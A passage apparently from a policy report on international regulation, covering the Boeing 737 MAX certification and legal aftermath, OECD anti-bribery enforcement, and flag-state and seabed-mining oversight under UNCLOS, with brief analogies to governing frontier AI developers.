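Under Article 5 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a finding that a Boeing employee signed on the FAA's behalf would probably count as an act of the United States. The *Bosnia* test of knowledge also seems to count against the United States. Weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent airlines instructions for handling the fault and let the aircraft fly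 while Boeing rewrote the software. Indonesia and Ethiopia never brought a claim against the United States, so no tribunal has examined either argument.

### The order in which states grounded the aircraft

The Ethiopian crash happened on 10 March 2019. China was the first state to ground the MAX, the next day, although its airlines had about a quarter of the worldwide fleet. Indonesia followed the same day as China, while the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.

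On Tuesday, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and other European states suspended flights of the aircraft, and by evening EASA had done so for the whole EU. The FAA's acting head said that day that his agency's review gave "no basis" for grounding it. On Wednesday, Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The United States grounded it a few hours later, citing the same data and new evidence from the crash site.

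The United States, as the state of design, had the most information and the clearest duty, but it was among the last to act. The regulators that moved first had no proof of a common cause, but they thought it was enough that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed minutes after take-off within five months. The FAA wanted data before it grounded an aircraft. That rule is defensible in ordinary cases, but here it put the burden of proof on the people who doubted the aircraft.

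After other regulators lost confidence in the FAA, they no longer treated its approval as sufficient. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a twenty-month grounding. EASA reviewed the flight controls itself and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Passenger flights on the MAX did not resume in China until January 2023.

### What the joint international review found

In April 2019 the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU, to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, chaired the group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported that October.

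The reviewers found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Boeing had described it in separate documents and had not updated all of them as the software became more powerful. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted on the FAA's behalf, and found that the office supervising them had too few experienced specialists.

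Powerful states rarely let foreign regulators, in this case including a Chinese one, criticise their work in public. The FAA had asked for the review, but it had little choice if it wanted other states to accept its certificates again. Those states could influence the FAA without a court ruling because they had the right to refuse the aircraft.

### How the American criminal case ended

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. The charge did not concern the deaths or the design. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted the conduct, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the company kept its promises for three years. The settlement totaled $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

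On 5 January 2024, two days before the term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors concluded in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December.

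In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Although Boeing had misled its regulator and then broken its first agreement, it could choose its own compliance consultant, whereas the abandoned plea deal had provided for an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

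O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but held that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government, according to FlightGlobal.

The families appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. On the 2025 agreement, the court found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. The court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature, and their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that it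 was now too late. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its ruling took effect in June.

Boeing therefore has no conviction, although prosecutors could revive the charge if it breaks the 2025 agreement. Civil claims continue. In August 2026, a Chicago jury awarded US$29 million to relatives of an Irish-born UN employee who died in the Ethiopian crash (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). Boeing's largest loss came when regulators closed their airspace to the plane. By most estimates, the grounding cost the company some $20 billion, far more than the prosecution did.

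### One regulator's certificate and a developer's own checks

When regulators eventually grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, 59 airlines had 387 of the aircraft, all dependent on the same original approval. Recognizing another regulator's approval saves a country from repeating the work, but it also spreads that regulator's mistakes to every country that trusts it. No regulator grounded the aircraft after the Lion Air crash, because all of them were relying on the FAA's account of the fault. Brazil's regulator had done slightly better before the crash by running its own evaluation and listing MCAS among the changes that pilots had to learn.

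Few states could repeat the whole certification of an airliner, and most are already short of inspectors. The Brazilian example suggests a less demanding remedy, in which several expert regulators each closely examine what is new in a design and get the documents directly from the developer. States that buy the aircraft can then compare the regulators' opinions. Host states of a frontier lab would need the same access, but they would find it harder to refuse a product, since any state can keep an aircraft out of its airspace but a model in a foreign data centre can reach users over the internet.

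A regulator probably has to let a developer do some of its own checks when the developer has more experts. The MAX showed that this practice becomes dangerous when a new feature can cause a disaster, the company's staff face deadline pressure, and officials know only what the company tells them. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

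The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in November 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the production line, where the Alaska Airlines fault had started.

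## The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and multinational companies

Any government has an economic reason to go easy on an exporter as large as Boeing. The Anti-Bribery Convention requires governments to ignore that reason, at least when the crime is bribing foreign officials, while the Chicago Convention has no such requirement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, sponsored the Anti-Bribery Convention, which governments signed in December 1997 and which took effect in February 1999. Each party must punish companies within its jurisdiction that bribe foreign officials to win business. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), the 46 parties and Ukraine, which is joining, account for more than two-thirds of world exports. China and India have not joined.

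### Why the treaty suits companies active in many countries

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) requires its parties to make it a crime to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign official, directly or through a middleman, to obtain or keep business. Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable for this offence, but leaves the test of liability to national law. Under Article 3, penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. If a country does not apply criminal law to companies, it must make them subject to non-criminal fines. Every party must also be able to confiscate the proceeds of a bribe or impose a comparable financial penalty.

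Under Article 4, several states can have jurisdiction over the same company. A party must claim jurisdiction when any part of the bribery happens on its territory, and a party that can prosecute its nationals for other crimes committed abroad must be able to prosecute them for foreign bribery too. If the London office of a French company bribes an Indonesian official through a bank in New York, Britain and the United States could each argue that part of the offence took place on their territory, and France could prosecute as the home state. If one of them asks, they must consult about which should take the case, but none has to give way. The rules are weaker when a foreign subsidiary pays the bribe itself, because prosecutors in the parent's country must usually show that the parent took part or that some of the offence happened on their own territory.

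Under Article 5, investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by "considerations of national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state, or by the identity of the people or companies involved. The treaties on biological weapons, cybercrime and aviation have no equivalent rule. A prosecutor may still drop a case for lack of evidence, so whether a state breaches Article 5 depends on its reasons for dropping a case, which governments seldom put in writing. The parties monitor each other under Article 12, but no clause lets one party take another to court.

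### How the parties examine each other

The parties to the Convention review each other's laws and enforcement through the Working Group on Bribery, a body of officials from all the parties that meets several times a year in Paris. Phase 1 of these peer reviews compares a country's statute with the treaty, Phase 2 looks at how the country applies the statute, and Phases 3 and 4 focus on enforcement and on advice the country has not followed.

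Two other parties provide the lead examiners for each review. The examiners visit the country, question its prosecutors and ministries, and hear from companies, academics and campaigners. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, the group adopts its report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto it. The OECD publishes the report with its recommendations, and the country has to report back on them. In the Biological Weapons Convention's working group, by contrast, one government can block any decision.

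When a country does little, the OECD Working Group on Bribery increases the pressure gradually. The *Public Summary Record* (2025) of its March meeting that year shows most of the steps. The group agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient, and invited Denmark's ambassador to its next meeting after Denmark filed its reports late. It had recently sent missions to Slovenia and Peru. The further steps listed in the OECD's *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery* are public statements and a warning to take extra care in dealing with the country's companies. Such a warning could hurt exporters much as an EU ban hurts airlines, but only if banks and customers acted on it.

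Spain shows that a government can leave peer-review recommendations unimplemented for years. The National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025) reports that, of 70 recommendations from 2022, Spain had carried out 15 fully and 21 partly, and had done nothing on the other 34. Peer review has been better at getting laws passed than at getting them enforced. Most parties now have adequate statutes, according to Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, and Daniel in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (2026). They also warn that reviewers rely heavily on figures that governments supply about themselves, which are least reliable when a government has stopped enforcing.

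### How many parties enforce the law

By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 315 companies and 752 individuals for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and imposed 201 further sanctions in civil or administrative proceedings. The 315 companies amount to only about a dozen a year across all 46 parties. Most of the increase since 2021 came from cases against companies, often through settlements without a trial. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards.

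The OECD figures also show that sixteen parties had never reported any sanctions. The United States has historically been the most active party. Belgium convicted five people and sanctioned no companies between its 2013 and 2025 reviews, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*. Mexico had no foreign-bribery investigations open in March 2025.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, grades enforcement by 47 leading exporting countries, including four that are not parties to the Convention. It rates a country as an active enforcer if its investigations, charges and sanctions are in proportion to its share of world exports.

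| Year of report | Active enforcers | Their share of world exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 27% |
| 2020 | 4 (United States, Britain, Switzerland, Israel) | 16.5% |
| 2022 | 2 (United States, Switzerland) | 11.8% |

The earlier figures come from Insurance Journal (2020), which also reported that China, Hong Kong and India opened no foreign-bribery investigations from 2016 to 2019. The 2022 figures come from Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022). A country's grade can fall because a few large cases have ended, so the table exaggerates sudden changes. It still shows that most of the world's exports came from countries that rarely punished foreign bribery.

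### How American cases moved other governments

The United States outlawed foreign bribery in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, after hundreds of American companies admitted making questionable payments. For two decades no other country had such a law, and Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999. American firms complained that they were losing contracts, and the US government pressed other countries for a treaty.

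The American law also covers foreign companies that list securities in the United States. Siemens, a German engineering group listed on the New York Stock Exchange, settled bribery cases in Germany and the United States in December 2008 and paid roughly $800 million in each country. German prosecutors had raided its offices two years earlier, so the enforcement was a joint effort.

France is a better example of one state's cases influencing another. In 2014 the French engineering company Alstom pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $772 million. French courts had convicted hardly any companies of foreign bribery, and many politicians resented the money going to Washington. A 2019 report for the French government accused the United States of using its bribery law as a weapon of economic war (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, *FCPA Enforcement*, 2026).

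In 2016 France passed a law that required large companies to run anti-corruption programmes and let prosecutors settle with companies in return for a fine. American prosecutions of French companies gave the government a practical reason to act, because a company that France did not punish might pay its fine to the American treasury. Criticism from the OECD Working Group on Bribery and domestic scandals also played a part. In 2018 the bank Société Générale settled with France and the United States over bribes in Libya, and France received half of the $585 million penalty. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States, and France received more than half.

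Joint settlements, in which several states act together against a company, have since become common. The OECD counted 31 between December 2008 and March 2026, according to anticor.world (2026).

### Britain drops the BAE inquiry

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating payments by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, connected to its sales of military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. By late 2006 investigators were about to obtain records of Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives threatened to end counterterrorism cooperation and withdraw from a deal for Typhoon fighters. Newspapers reported that the Saudis might buy French aircraft instead.

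The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, stopped the investigation in December 2006 after ministers and the British ambassador told him that losing Saudi intelligence would put British lives at risk. The government maintained that commercial interests had played no part. Saudi Arabia signed the £4.4 billion Typhoon contract the following September.

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision and won in the High Court in April 2008, where the judges thought the SFO had given in too easily to a threat. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed that ruling. The Law Lords held that Wardle could lawfully weigh the danger to life against the value of a prosecution. They did not decide whether he had complied with Article 5, because he had testified that he would have stopped the investigation even if the treaty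 forbade it, and Parliament had not made Article 5 part of British law.

Article 5 forbids relations with another state from influencing a case but does not mention national security, and the threat came from another state. If a government can avoid the article by describing a diplomatic threat as a security risk, a powerful customer can stop almost any case. But a real threat to life is hard for any prosecutor to ignore, and the treaty contains no guidance on how to respond to one.

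American prosecutors opened their own investigation in 2007, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to making false statements about its compliance programme and paid a $400 million fine. The court papers described benefits that BAE had given to a Saudi official. In October 2008 the Working Group criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws and warned that trading partners and development banks might check British companies more closely.

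### Failure to prevent bribery

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. Under the old law, prosecutors had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was involved, which is very difficult in a large multinational. Section 7 created an offence of failing to prevent bribery. A company commits it if an employee, agent or subsidiary acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. The company's only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The offence applies to any company that does part of its business in Britain, wherever it is incorporated and wherever the bribe is paid.

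Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 reverses the usual burden of proof on supervision. Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a prosecutor generally has to show that poor supervision made an employee's crime possible, whereas under section 7 the company, which holds most of the evidence, has to show that its supervision was adequate. Australia introduced a similar offence in 2024.

In May 2026, the SFO used section 7 against Ultra Electronics, a British defence company. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), a joint venture that Ultra had set up hired a "fixer" to influence the award of an airport contract in Oman, and people associated with the company allegedly bribed officials in Algeria. Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs, and the SFO suspended the prosecution for three years.

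The SFO had earlier broken off talks because it doubted that Ultra was willing to cooperate, and resumed them only after the company changed hands. It settled partly because it thought convicting a large defence contractor could harm the public. That is a respectable reason for leniency, but it means a company's importance to the state still counts in its favour.

### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14209* (White House, 2025), which told the attorney general to start no new investigations or cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review all existing ones. The order claimed that enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement*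 (2025), complained that the law barred American companies from practices common among their competitors.

Few governments have stated so openly the motive that Article 5 forbids. The administration could argue that every party may set its prosecutors' priorities and that the article covers only individual cases, but that reading would leave the rule with little effect, since a government could do by general instruction what it may not do case by case. Other parties, which had no stronger remedy they could use quickly, voiced concern in the Working Group that March and asked the United States to report back in June.

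Some cases ended during the pause, including one against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). Enforcement resumed in June under new guidelines. One of their aims is "limiting undue burdens on American companies that operate abroad", according to Steptoe's *DOJ's New FCPA Enforcement Guidelines*. Prosecutors are to concentrate on drug cartels, national security, serious misconduct and bribery that causes identifiable American firms to lose business.

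The last of these priorities is the least clearly compatible with the treaty. It covers foreign companies that bribe their way past American rivals but not American companies that do the same to foreign rivals. However, the guidelines define serious misconduct broadly enough to cover many earlier prosecutions, so the effect depends largely on which cases officials choose to bring.

In 2025 the Justice Department brought seven actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), only two of them against companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Act against listed companies, brought none. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* calls this the lowest level of enforcement since the firm began counting in 2010. In May 2026 the department asked a court to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged $265 million bribery scheme, arguing that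 India was better placed to deal with it.

But the United States still enforces its foreign bribery law. In July 2026 it reached a settlement with Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, that suspended bribery charges for three years. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) recorded two guilty pleas by former sales and corporate executives. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reported that in November the Justice Department brought its first case under a newer law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes. The United States also still holds other countries to the standard. In July 2026 it announced a 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly on the grounds that Brazil did too little against corruption.

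### Why a government spares its own exporter

A simple example shows the incentive. Two equally good firms from different countries compete for a contract that would bring a profit of 100. A bribe costs 20, whether or not it works. If neither firm bribes, or both do, each has an even chance of winning. If only one bribes, it wins. The table gives the expected profit of one country's firm, assuming that firms bribe whenever their government lets them.

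| | Rival's government enforces | Rival's government does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own government enforces | 50 | 0 |
| Own government does not | 80 | 30 |

A government that cares only about its own firm's profit does better by not enforcing, whatever the rival government does. If both governments reason this way, each firm expects a profit of 30 instead of the 50 it could expect if both enforced. Governments also make this argument against regulating AI developers before rival governments do.

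A treaty helps only if each side believes the other will comply. American prosecutions of foreign firms reduced the need for that trust. If a third state can reach both companies and reliably fines any briber 60, a firm that bribes expects to earn 20 against an honest rival, instead of the 50 it would earn by being honest, and to lose 30 against a rival that also bribes. Neither firm gains by bribing, even if its own government does nothing. Real fines are far less certain, and few states have a market that foreign companies cannot afford to leave.

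The American complaint about rivals had some basis, since most exporting countries did not actively enforce their foreign-bribery laws and China was outside the treaty. But pausing enforcement makes the problem worse because, as Bonucci and Daniel argue, a state that relaxes enforcement to help its own companies invites every other party to do the same.

Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-bribery taskforce in March 2025, and all three have since settled or pursued cases against companies. But the taskforce gives its members no shared jurisdiction, so each government must still decide whether to prosecute its own exporters.

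## Ships and seabed mines, where the company picks its state

A shipowner can choose which state will regulate a ship and can switch to another later, whereas most companies that bribe foreign officials cannot easily change their home state. A seabed miner can also choose, by setting up a subsidiary in a country willing to sponsor it. The choice decides which government owes due diligence, and some owners will prefer a government that asks little of them.

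The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) covers both shipping and seabed mining. It has 172 parties, but the United States is not one of them.

### How an owner chooses a flag

Under Article 91 of UNCLOS, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. The article requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state but does not define one. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court that UNCLOS created, held that other states cannot use the lack of a genuine link as grounds to reject a ship's registration. The judges said the requirement exists to make the flag state's control more effective.

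Article 94 obliges the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. It must have them surveyed, make sure they carry qualified officers, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents. If another state has clear grounds to think control is lacking, it can report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate. On the high seas, only the flag state may normally enforce rules against a ship, so other governments depend heavily on its diligence.

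The detailed standards on fire safety, pollution and training come from treaties that governments negotiate at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The flag state certifies that each ship meets them, but most flag states delegate the surveys to classification societies, private firms that the shipowner hires and pays. This creates a conflict of interest like the one at Boeing, except that a shipowner who dislikes a strict surveyor can try another society.

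At the start of 2026, the largest ship registries were those of Liberia (447 million tonnes of carrying capacity), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million), according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. With Singapore and Hong Kong, they accounted for 58 per cent of the world's capacity, but the biggest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the German shipping institute ISL, counts some 5,400 ships under the Liberian flag and only 789 under the Greek one.

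Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and earn fees from them. Private companies in Virginia manage the Liberian and Marshallese registers for those governments. The large open registries do fairly well on the usual measures, even though this arrangement seems to invite lax supervision. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, but its criteria include government inspection results. Large registries have reputations to protect, and the worst problems are now among small registries and ships with no genuine registration.

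### Ships that hide their flag or insurance

Many of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, mostly ageing tankers that carry Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil in ways meant to get round sanctions. Some move to another registry whenever a government removes them from its own. Others fly a false flag, claiming the nationality of a state that never registered them.

No reliable total exists because these owners work hard to avoid being counted. By December 2025, the EU had sanctioned nearly 600 ships linked to Russia's shadow fleet, though many had a valid flag. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Helsinki think tank, counted 113 ships that had carried Russian oil under a false flag in the first nine months of 2025.

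Insurance is harder to measure. The twelve mutual insurers of the International Group cover about 90 per cent of ocean-going tonnage against oil-spill and similar claims. A ship outside the group may have sound cover from another insurer, a policy from an insurer whose finances nobody can check, or forged papers. A coastal state may not learn which of these the ship has until after a spill.

Panama has removed many shadow-fleet ships and set age limits, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. That protects Panama's reputation, but a tanker it expels can join a weaker registry or claim a fictitious one. The IMO's legal committee is working on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they will not be mandatory.

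### What a port can do about a bad flag

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not make Liberia supervise its ships better, but most ships that pass their coasts also use their ports. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) and agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. It now covers most European coastal states and Canada.

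A port state can inspect a foreign ship without the flag state's permission, because the ship is in the port state's territory. Inspectors apply the IMO treaties that their own country has accepted, and they treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than others. An owner therefore gains no advantage in these ports by registering a ship in a state that has not joined a treaty.

A shared database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type and age, its past faults, and the records of its flag, classification society and operating company. A high-risk ship faces an inspection about every six months, while a low-risk one may go two or three years without one. Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and general condition, and look more closely if they find grounds for concern. They detain a ship with dangerous faults until the owner repairs them, and the owner pays for the delay.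 After repeated detentions, the Paris authorities can ban a ship from all their ports.

The Paris MoU uses the same inspections to grade flags. Its White, Grey and Black lists are based on three years of inspections and detentions and cover flags with at least 30 inspections (Paris MoU, 2026). The formula has long used a 7 per cent detention rate as its benchmark, with a margin for chance. For a flag with *n* inspections, the two limits are 0.07*n* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*n* × 0.07 × 0.93)). A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White list.

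| Inspections in three years | Detentions for White | Detentions for Grey | Detentions for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0–2 | 3–11 | 12 or more |
| 1,000 | 0–56 | 57–83 | 84 or more |

Ships under a flag on the Black list are inspected more often, so good owners have a reason to leave, and the registry loses their fees when they do. But the standard is lenient enough that a large flag with an average detention rate falls well within the White list.

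Paris MoU authorities found faults in 9,879 of their 16,474 ship inspections in 2025, or 60 per cent, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, published by IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors. They detained ships 688 times and banned 19. The Paris MoU put the detention rate at 4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024, and its chairman and secretary-general have voiced concern about high rates for three years. The rate overstates how common dangerous ships are because inspectors choose risky ships more often. A rise could also mean that inspectors have become stricter.

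The Paris MoU's Asia-Pacific counterpart, the Tokyo MoU, reported 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships in 2025. It also claims that accidents have fallen and that the trend correlates strongly with detention rates, according to WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. Ships also became safer for other reasons in those years, so the correlation is weak evidence of what inspections achieved. The two systems can also rate the same flag differently. Lloyd's List reports that Panama is on the Grey List in Paris and the White List in Tokyo.

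### Which ships stay away

Paris MoU inspectors cannot check ships that never enter a member's port. The most important of these are the tankers that load oil at Russia's Baltic ports and sail through the Danish straits to India or China. Russia took part in the Paris MoU until the other members suspended it in 2022. Coastal states have few powers over a foreign ship that is only passing, and operators of shadow-fleet tankers have good reason not to stop.

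A false flag weakens that protection, because a warship may board a ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects the ship has no nationality. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which claimed a Djibouti flag that Djibouti did not confirm. Inspectors found 40 faults, and Estonia let the ship go about two weeks later. In September French forces boarded the same tanker, which by then had another name and claimed to be from Benin.

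These tankers still have to deliver their oil, and they face safety inspectors in China, which is a member of the Tokyo MoU, and in India, which belongs to a similar arrangement for the Indian Ocean. But they avoid the ports of the governments most determined to stop them. Port control works best when the governments at both ends of a voyage want the same rule.

Coastal states can also pursue the companies behind a ship. When the Maltese-flagged *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, French prosecutors charged its classification society, RINA, and the oil company Total, which had chartered it. The defendants argued that France had no jurisdiction over a foreign ship outside its territorial waters, but France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. Total was fined €375,000, the maximum, and the defendants also had to pay some €200 million in damages.

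### What a mining sponsor owes

On paper, UNCLOS controls seabed mining more tightly than shipping. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the treaty calls the Area, is the "common heritage of mankind", and nobody may mine it without a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Many cover the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where potato-sized nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, so it has not licensed any.

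Under Article 153, a private company also needs sponsorship from a state party whose nationality it has or whose nationals effectively control it. Article 139 makes states parties responsible for ensuring that such companies follow the treaty. A company can meet the nationality test by incorporating a subsidiary in a country willing to sponsor it.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, agreed to sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The *Written Statement* of IUCN, the global conservation union, records that Nauru feared it might not be able to pay compensation for an accident. Nauru's questions led the Authority to request an opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of ITLOS that handles mining. The Chamber gave its opinion on 1 February 2011.

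The judges held that the "obligation to ensure" is an obligation of conduct, which requires a sponsor to "deploy adequate means" to make the contractor comply. The sponsor must adopt laws and administrative measures and keep them under review, and a private contract with the company is not enough. The care it owes rises with the risk and can change as scientists learn more. The sponsor also has duties of its own, including taking a precautionary approach and ensuring that the contractor assesses the environmental impact.

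Nauru had hoped that developing countries would have lighter obligations. The Chamber refused, because companies from rich countries would then set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter supervision. It did not want to encourage "sponsoring States 'of convenience'", a phrase that recalls flags of convenience in shipping. It did allow a state's capabilities to have some effect on how it applies the precautionary approach. The climate opinion of 2025 gave a state's means much more weight, but in that field companies do not usually seek out the poorest state as their regulator.

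The contractor must pay for damage that its wrongful acts cause. The sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. Suppose a mining accident does $300 million of harm and the contractor, a subsidiary with few assets, can pay $50 million. If the state had good laws and enforced them with care, it owes nothing, and the other $250 million goes unpaid.

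The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund. The draft mining rules include a compensation fund, but negotiators have not finished the rules. The gap exists because due diligence is an obligation of conduct, and any treaty with such an obligation will have the same gap unless it also requires insurance, a fund or a guarantee from the parent company. Victims may be no better off if the sponsor was careless, since Nauru could hardly pay $250 million either.

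### The Metals Company leaves by another door

NORI signed its 15-year exploration contract in July 2011. Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd, sponsored by Tonga, signed another in 2012. Both now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete the commercial mining rules, but the Authority missed the deadline. Companies may still apply for mining contracts, as DLA Piper's *Deep sea mining uncovered part three* (2025) explains, but without rules neither they nor their lenders can know the terms.

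In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission from the United States instead. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license Americans to mine in international waters. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and five days later the subsidiary applied for one mining permit and two exploration licences. The mining area it requested is widely understood to be part of the area NORI explores under its contract with the Authority.

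In 1984 the United States reached an understanding with seven other industrial countries that treated deep-sea mining as a freedom of the high seas. The body preparing for UNCLOS to take effect rejected any regime incompatible with the treaty. All seven of the other countries later joined UNCLOS, leaving the United States as the only one of the eight outside it, according to the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore.

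The Metals Company kept its contracts with the Authority. In July 2025 the Authority's Council, its executive body, asked for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. An AFP report carried by TerraDaily called the wording a clear reference to the company, which could lose its exploration contracts. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that by February 2026 all 21 contractors had reported that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful.

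In March the Authority asked NORI whether it had contributed, directly or indirectly, to anyone's appropriation of the seabed outside the treaty, and whether it had shared exploration data. The data matter because an American application for the same area would be worth far less without NORI's surveys. NORI asked for the legal basis of the questions, and in June NORI and its Tongan sister company each sued the Authority. These were the first contested cases the Seabed Disputes Chamber had received.

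NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry while the case went on, but the judges did not do so. Their order of 18 July, summarised in ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), requires the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the government of Nauru (now Naoero) presented the order as a unanimous win for NORI. That is only partly right, because the inquiry continues. The judges also observed that a contractor has no independent title to seabed minerals and that its rights come entirely from the treaty regime.

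Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract to July 2031. NORI can therefore keep its rights under the treaty while its American sister company seeks a permit outside it. The Authority could still act on the inquiry's findings, but it had its easiest chance to make the group choose between the two routes when the contract was about to expire.

### Where the American application stands

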